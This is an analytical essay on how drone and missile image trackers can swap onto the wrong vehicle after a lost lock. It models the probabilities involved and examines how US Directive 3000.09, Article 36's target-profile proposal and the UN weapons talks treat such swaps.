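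Accounts of the incident differ. The Ministry of Defence's statement, which a user copied into the forum thread *RAF Harrier Pilot moves LGB off TGT on Purpose* (2009), mentions one bomb. Helmand Blog's *RAF Pilot saved villagers by steering smart bomb away from villagers* (2009), a copy of a press report, dates the attack to the end of 2008. StrategyPage's *A Smart Bomb With A Heart* (2009) dates it to September 2009 and credits new NATO rules. The earlier date is more credible because the press report quotes the pilot at length. NATO tightened its rules only in July 2009, so an attack in 2008 would have come under the RAF's own rules. According to AIN, RAF commanders said the change brought NATO's force in Afghanistan into line with strict procedures the RAF had long followed.

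The Harrier abort depended on the aircraft's live picture, the radio to the ground commander and the laser light that the bomb was following. The tracking had not failed in either case. The Fourth Law's drone was diving at the right car, and the Harrier's crosshairs were on the right vehicle. Both cases show that a person with a working link can stop an attack, but not that the person would notice a lock on the wrong object in time.

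### How quickly a vehicle can disappear among others

If nobody can step in, the weapon's best choice depends on how long the target has been out of sight. Suppose that the tracker loses a vehicle that can drive at 10 metres a second in any direction. After 5 seconds it may be anywhere within 50 metres of where it disappeared, an area of:

π × 50² ≈ 7,850 square metres

Now suppose that similar vehicles are scattered at random, with one per 10,000 square metres on average. The circle contains 0.785 of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is:

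1 − e^(−0.785) ≈ 0.54

There is thus a 54% chance that at least one other similar vehicle is inside the area the weapon has to search. If the software cannot tell the vehicles apart and picks one at random, it picks the designated vehicle 69% of the time on average. It is always right when there is no other vehicle, right half the time when there is one other, and right less often when there are more.

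The circle's area grows with the square of the time, so the risk rises slowly at first and then quickly. After 1 second the area is only 314 square metres.

Vehicles are rarely scattered at random. The risk is close to zero on an empty road, but in a convoy with vehicles 40 metres apart, the 50-metre circle includes the vehicles directly in front and behind, so it almost certainly contains a similar vehicle.

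A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres in those 5 seconds. If it was closer than that when it lost the vehicle, it has already arrived or had to turn away. Returning to loiter gives an operator time to look, but the circle the vehicle could be in keeps growing. After 30 seconds its radius is 300 metres, and at the same density it contains about 28 similar vehicles on average.

### When a second search pays

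Whether a 69% chance is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let V be the value of hitting the right object, C the cost of hitting a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the match the software finds is correct. If breaking off counts as zero, attacking the match is worth:

*p*V − (1 − *p*)C

This is positive only if:

*p* > C / (V + C)

If a wrong strike costs as much as a right one gains, the match has to be correct more than half the time. If it costs nine times as much, the match has to be correct more than 90% of the time. The table applies this rule to the random choice described above:

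| Time since the loss | Chance that a similar vehicle is in the circle | Chance that a random pick is right | Searching pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3% | 98% | 63 V |
| 2 seconds | 12% | 94% | 16 V |
| 5 seconds | 54% | 69% | 2.3 V |
| 10 seconds | 96% | 30% | 0.4 V |

Real software compares appearance and motion, so it should usually do better than a random pick. But if the target has driven into a garage, every match is wrong. In the earlier example of a truck lost in smoke, where one re-lock in three was wrong, searching again is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong strike is less than twice the benefit of a right one.

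The rule changes if the weapon can come back. Suppose that a right strike is worth 100 and a wrong one costs 300, so the match must be correct 75% of the time. If an aborted Switchblade or Hero keeps a chance of a later attack worth 40, breaking off is worth 40 instead of zero, and the threshold rises to:

(300 + 40) / (100 + 300) = 85%

If breaking off is harmful, for instance because a drone with a live warhead would fall into a village, the threshold for accepting a match drops, to 65% at a harm of 40. The threshold should therefore be higher for a munition that can return to loiter than for an FPV drone on its only run.

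Continuing to the last known point is the better choice for a parked target. Even if the target is moving, the weapon is unlikely to hit another vehicle by chance. If a vehicle covers 20 square metres and there is one per 10,000 square metres, the chance of a direct hit is about 0.2%, far below the 31% chance of a wrong pick after five seconds. But the blast also harms people near that point, and no one has checked who they are.

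Someone also has to set values for *p*, V and C. The confidence score cannot stand in for *p*, since a look-alike can score high too. A maker could estimate *p* only from trials with several similar vehicles in view. V and C are judgements for commanders and governments, and C varies from place to place. A swap to the next truck may hardly matter on a road that only enemy trucks use, but in a town it may kill a family.

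### The case for searching and the case for aborting

The military case for a second search rests partly on avoiding wasted missions. Only 10 to 15% of missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed under manual control, and each further launch takes time and exposes the crew. If a tree hides the designated truck for half a second, the truck is still the right target when it reappears. FLIR argues, in terms of "cost per effect", that software which recovers a lost target can justify a higher price because more drones hit something. That argument holds only if hits on the wrong object are not counted, and a crew whose link has failed cannot correct a wrong re-lock.

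Those who favour aborting argue that the operator examined only one object, and that a re-lock after several seconds may put the weapon on another that nobody has examined. Bode and Watts want governments to keep real-time, direct human assessment of each targeting decision as a legal and ethical safeguard, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons also sets requirements for lost communications. A military planner would reply that jamming makes such assessment impossible during the last few hundred metres, and that a weapon which aborts at every interruption would seldom reach a defended target. An aborted FPV drone also comes down with its explosive still on board.

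The example supports letting the drone search briefly before it gives up. A search of no more than a second or two keeps the chance of a correct match above 90%, even with software that cannot tell vehicles apart, though two seconds may be too long in a convoy. After that, the drone would break off, or aim for open ground if it could not. Brimstone's crews were already setting distance limits in 2006, and a time limit is no harder to build.

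All of these safeguards start only when the software detects a loss of lock, and it may not detect one when the track swaps between two similar trucks.

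## The US directive on semi-autonomous weapons and the link to the operator's choice

A swap that the software does not detect is a problem for rule-writers as well as designers, because a rule that takes effect only when someone notices a fault will not take effect. The best-known rules for weapons of this kind are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary of defense. The directive binds only US forces, so it does not govern the Ukrainian and Russian drones described earlier. Neither version mentions a track that moves to another object, so how the directive treats one has to be inferred from its definitions.

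The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials and commentators often cite it as requiring a "human in the loop", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it does not. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

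### What the operator has to select

The directive allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The weapon must also be *intended* to engage only targets the operator selected. A module whose track swaps in one attack out of a hundred remains semi-autonomous, because the swap is unintended.

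The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator selects a column of six trucks, a swap from the third truck to the fourth leaves the weapon on a selected target, which the directive permits. If the operator selected only the third truck, the same swap puts the weapon on a truck that nobody selected. A unit could therefore reduce the number of swaps that count as errors, without improving the tracking, by designating columns instead of single vehicles, but it would then have to be sure that every vehicle in the column was a valid target.

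A general class or type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. The Ukrainian pilot Mex described a system that moves its lock to a car the software recognises near the pilot's mark. "A car" is a general class, so unless only one car is there, it is hard to argue that the pilot selected the car the drone hits.

Groups can also break up. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The article says that letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the formation. The size of the search area supports this argument. A tank moving at 10 metres a second can be 12 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search about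 450 square kilometres and could find tanks that were never in the formation.

### The basket at one moment

A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that its acquisition basket contains nothing but selected targets. The definition sets no minimum probability. Suppose that the basket is a square 200 metres on each side, and that similar vehicles are scattered at random:

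| Where the seeker activates | Similar vehicles per square kilometre | Chance that the basket contains no other similar vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Empty country | 1 | 96% |
| Busy road network | 10 | 67% |
| Town | 100 | 2% |

A crew in the town could follow the best available tactics and still almost certainly have objects other than the selected target in the seeker's acquisition basket. It is unclear whether the missile would still count as semi-autonomous, because "maximize" could mean making the probability that only the selected target is in the basket as high as conditions allow, or it could imply that this probability must also be high.

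The condition also applies only when the seeker activates. It does not cover a truck that drives into view two seconds later and draws the track away, or the unplanned basket in which a tracker searches again after losing its target. The directive does not apply the same test to every new search, though that would be a natural extension.

### Ending the attack or asking the operator

Under the 2023 version, a weapon should complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the earlier version limited only the time and that the standard of proof is now softer. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behave this way, and now have to provide "sufficient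 confidence" that they do.

An unnoticed swap satisfies the limits on time and area. If two five-metre trucks stand in line three metres apart, their centres are 8 metres apart, and the drone reaches the wrong one at almost the same second as it would have reached the right one. The operator's choice of truck could count as one of the "other" constraints, which would make the swap a breach. But nothing prompts the drone to stop or ask the operator if its tracker registers a good match. The requirement can then take effect only before the attack, through tests that measure how often swaps happen. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence", and even 100 attacks without a swap cannot rule out a swap rate of about 3%, as calculated earlier.

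The requirement has more effect when the tracker does detect a loss. If the link is working, the weapon can return the decision to the operator. Otherwise, it has to end the attack unless it can still finish within the limits the operator intended. A long search for any truck would exceed those limits, though a short search for the same truck probably would not. A commander could set numerical limits, for example by allowing a search of two seconds within 20 metres of the last known position.

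### The rule for lost communications

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, as can happen when a drone is jammed, they would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The 2023 version does not repeat this rule.

The drafters may have thought the old rule unnecessary, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version sends weapons with such a mode to senior officials for review. But the two provisions treat swaps differently. The old rule covered what the weapon does after the link fails, while the newer provision covers modes that are intended to be autonomous. If a drone loses its link at 250 metres and its track then swaps, the question under the old rule is whether the drone selected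 a new target. Under the newer text, the swap can be treated as a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon.

### Which swaps are unintended engagements

Whether a wrong-object strike counts as an "unintended engagement" depends on whom or what the attackers meant to be "the targets of U.S. military operations". A swap from a military truck to a civilian van clearly counts. A swap from one enemy truck to another is less clear, because the definition refers to the targets of military operations, not the target of one attack. The operator did not mean to hit the second truck in this attack, but the commander may well have wanted every truck in that unit destroyed.

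The table applies the directive to an attack in which the operator marks an enemy truck:

| What happens | Unintended engagement? | Would the duty to stop or ask help? |
|---|---|---|
| The track swaps unnoticed to a civilian van | Yes | No, because nothing triggers it |
| The track swaps unnoticed to another enemy truck | Arguable | No, for the same reason |
| The track drifts onto rubble | Yes on a literal reading, though probably harmless | Only if the software detects the drift |
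| Smoke hides the truck and the drone locks onto another | Yes if the new truck is civilian, otherwise arguable | Yes, if the search goes beyond what the operator intended |
| The operator had marked the whole column, and the track swaps within it | No | No |

A military that counted only clear cases would leave out the second row, as the Ukrainian hit rates do. That may be reasonable for judging how much a weapon harms people. But for judging the tracker, the first two rows are the same error and differ only in what happened to be parked next to the target.

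The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided weapons. It therefore does not cover a laser spot that falls on the wrong building, presumably because the operator aims the laser until impact. That reasoning is weaker if an image tracker holds the laser on the target, since the tracker could drift and move the spot without any input from the operator.

### One truck and a description of a truck

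These gaps all arise because the operator chooses a particular object, but the tracker can identify it only by a description that other objects can also match.

Call the designated truck *a*. The operator's instruction amounts to:

hit *a*

The tracker's rule is closer to:

in each frame, follow the object *x* with the highest score *s*(*x*)

Here *s* measures resemblance to the template and, in many trackers, closeness to a predicted position. The two instructions lead to the same truck as long as *s*(*a*) is higher than the score of everything else the tracker considers. The tracker's rule does not refer to *a* itself. If a cloud lowers the designated truck's score to 0.86 and its neighbour scores 0.87, the tracker correctly applies its rule and switches to the neighbour, which the operator did not choose.

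Ordinary language has the same distinction. "The tallest person in the room" refers to someone else as soon as a taller person walks in, whereas a name keeps referring to the same person. A designation is meant to work like a name, but the software stores something more like a description, and a different object can become the best match for it.

Its history links the tracker to *a*. The template came from a picture of *a*, and each search starts where the last one ended. Smoke breaks this continuity, and when it clears, the tracker has only a description of the truck and a guess about its position. In a swap between crossing trucks, the track seems unbroken but ends up on the other truck.

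A more detailed description helps, and one that included a number plate would identify a single vehicle. But at 250 metres, the wide-angle camera in the earlier examples captures only six pixels of the vehicle, and a description based on those would fit most vehicles of that size.

### Target profiles

A 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, based a proposal for regulation on this kind of description. It distinguishes two ways of applying force. A person using a gun or an unguided bomb decides where and when the force will fall. With a landmine or a missile-defence system, the person leaves the place and time open, and the weapon applies force whenever its sensors detect something that fits the right pattern.

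Moyes calls that pattern a *target profile*, the set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force. The profile of a simple anti-personnel mine might be "a weight greater than 10 kilograms". The designer meant it for enemy soldiers, but children, cows and cars match it too. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which excludes more unintended targets. The weapon responds the same way to intended and unintended matches, and Moyes concludes that a profile can only approximate intent.

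A locked drone falls between the two categories. A person chose the object on live video, which nobody does with a mine. But the object may move, so the person has not fixed where and when the strike will occur. In the last seconds, software alone compares the picture with a stored pattern. In practice, designation creates a target profile from one example, and Moyes's model applies to the rest of the flight.

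Article 36 suggests prohibiting weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force, because a commander cannot foresee the effects of a profile that changes after activation. A tracker that updates its template changes its profile in flight, so the proposal, read literally, could prohibit most modern terminal guidance. Developers could reply that they update the template to keep it on the same truck, and that a fixed template would fail more often. In the 2004 car experiment the fixed template did fail, but the template copied from every frame drifted off the car, which is the outcome Moyes warns about.

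Moyes also argues that commanders need to know everything that will match a profile, including what they do not want to hit. A commander who destroys civilian cars with a weapon that homes on engine heat should not be able to claim not to know that civilian cars have hot engines. Testers can work out in advance what will match a mine's profile, but nobody can list the matches for a template made two seconds before the operator lets go. The commander then has to rely on general knowledge, such as that the tracker is unreliable among vehicles of the same model.

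### The case for calling a swap a malfunction

One view treats a track swap like a stray round. The operator chose a lawful target, but the equipment failed and the weapon hit something else. If a soldier's bullet ricochets into a bystander, neither the soldier nor the rifle chose the bystander.

The directive supports this view. Its definition of failure covers any inability to perform "as intended or designed", and it lists decoys, jamming, software errors and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes. It also allows for some failures. Minimising them means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and the Pentagon's research office oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. By this standard, a swap rate of 0.3% could be acceptable and one of 3% might not be, as with dud rates.

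A swapped track differs from a stray round in two ways. A stray round can go anywhere, but a weapon with a swapped track steers towards a vehicle and follows it if it moves. This makes it far more likely to hit another vehicle, as the earlier comparison between searching again and flying on to the last known point showed. A track can also swap without any part breaking. A tracker that follows the best match is working as designed, so inspecting the hardware will not find the fault.

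Calling the swap a malfunction also does not keep the human choice intact, as the position requires. The operator's decision and responsibility for taking the risk remain, but the decision was about one truck. The operator looked at that truck, judged it to be military and considered who was standing near it. None of those judgments applies to the truck the tracker switched to. A stray round also breaks the link between the operator's choice and what is hit.

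### The case for calling it a selection

The rival view is that a weapon that accepts a new object has in effect selected it. The directive's wording has moved toward this view. The Department of Defense's 2012 text defined target selection as the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the *identification* of a target for engagement. Under the 2023 wording, software that loses a truck, compares the five vehicles in view and locks onto the best match has identified a target for engagement without any person doing so. The change may only be tidier drafting, but it makes the rival view easier to argue.

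Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories, mainly defensive ones, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. If re-acquisition without an operator counted as selection, adding it to an existing drone through a software update could trigger the full review. Ukrainian developers who release updates every few weeks would need many waivers to work under such a rule.

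This view needs limits. A tracker chooses the best match thirty times a second, so if accepting a match counted as selecting a target, every lock would consist of hundreds of selections and every homing missile would be autonomous. The directive rules that out by listing terminal guidance among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Any tracker can also swap to the wrong object, so a definition based on what a weapon might do by accident would leave almost nothing in the semi-autonomous category.

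The two positions fit different cases. While the track is unbroken, the software's task is to follow the truck the operator designated, and a swap is a failure at that task. After a detected loss, a re-acquisition function is designed to choose among candidates without anyone watching. That is selection in any useful sense, even when it finds the right truck. A brief interruption falls between these cases. If a tree hides a truck moving at 10 metres a second for half a second, the truck can move only 5 metres in that time, so there is usually just one candidate. The software does more selecting as the gap lengthens and the search widens, so a rule could set the boundary as a maximum gap in seconds and a maximum search distance in metres.

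### Control over the outcome

Many campaigners and governments say such rules should protect "meaningful human control". In a 2015 primer for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of this control. First, people should make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon should be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that control is effective.

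This test applies to the whole practice rather than to a single attack. A pilot who knows that the lock tends to swap among similar trucks, and so uses it only on isolated vehicles, has control even if a swap happens once. Hitting the right truck every time does not show control if the pilot has never heard of swaps. The Ukrainian trial with a single armoured vehicle would not give the pilot this knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre also argued that a standard almost no weapon in history could meet would be of little use. A ban on every possible swap would be such a standard.

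The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions in a 2018 paper. Under the *tracking* condition, which is unrelated to image trackers, a system should respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, it should be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

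A swap clearly fails the first condition. The pilot marked the left-hand truck because a soldier had climbed out of it, and the template contains nothing about that reason. Whether a swap fails the second condition depends on what people knew. If the maker measured the swap rate, the commander accepted it and the pilot understood it, the strike traces back to all three. If nobody measured it, the strike traces back to people who could not have known what they were accepting.

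A bullet doesn't respond to reasons after it leaves the barrel either, but it is in the air for only a second or so and goes roughly where the shooter pointed it. A drone with an Underdog module, locked at its longest range, steers itself for about 80 seconds. In that time other vehicles can cross the target's path, and the operator's reasons for attacking can stop applying.

The real-time human assessment that Bode and Watts call for would rule out a re-lock without human confirmation. It would do less against an unnoticed swap, because an operator who sees a steady box around a truck may assume it is the same truck. The directive requires controls that give "transparent feedback on system status", but a lock signal that shows only the tracker's state can meet that wording even when the box is on the wrong vehicle. More helpful feedback might show the image from the moment of designation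 next to the current one and warn the operator whenever a similar vehicle comes close.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

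Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update to the directive could pose to US and allied troops. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits the judgment of commanders and operators. Shorter testing could easily miss track swaps, which are rare in simple scenes and show up only in trials with several similar vehicles. Just Security recommends that the update define how tightly bounded a target group must be, which would also settle whether a swap inside a scattered column is an error.

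### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. According to Article 36, by 2019 they broadly agreed that people, not machines, must apply the law and that some form of human control is necessary, but they have not agreed on what form. An article in The Cove contrasts the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also records a joint statement by 42 states to the convention's expert group in September 2025.

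*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026) reported that the talks had still produced no binding rules, although the UN secretary-general had set 2026 as the target for a treaty. A growing number of states wanted to negotiate one, while the United States, China and Russia tended to resist new obligations. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could block a binding text at its Seventh Review Conference, due in November.

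No binding text was in place by August, so no treaty rule governed a change of target after a person had selected one. The draft under discussion in the expert group in 2025 described the weapons at issue, in substance, as those that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Under that wording, as under the US directive, the treatment of a swap depends on whether accepting a new object counts as "selecting" it. States that consider existing law sufficient would say that an attacker must already take feasible precautions to spare civilians, which could include not using a swap-prone lock in civilian traffic. That obligation would not cover a swap between two military trucks.

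The closest model for an explicit clause is the 2012 US directive, under which a weapon that lost its communications link could engage only targets that a person had already selected. To cover track swaps, a clause would also have to apply while the link is working and require makers to test with objects that resemble the target in view.
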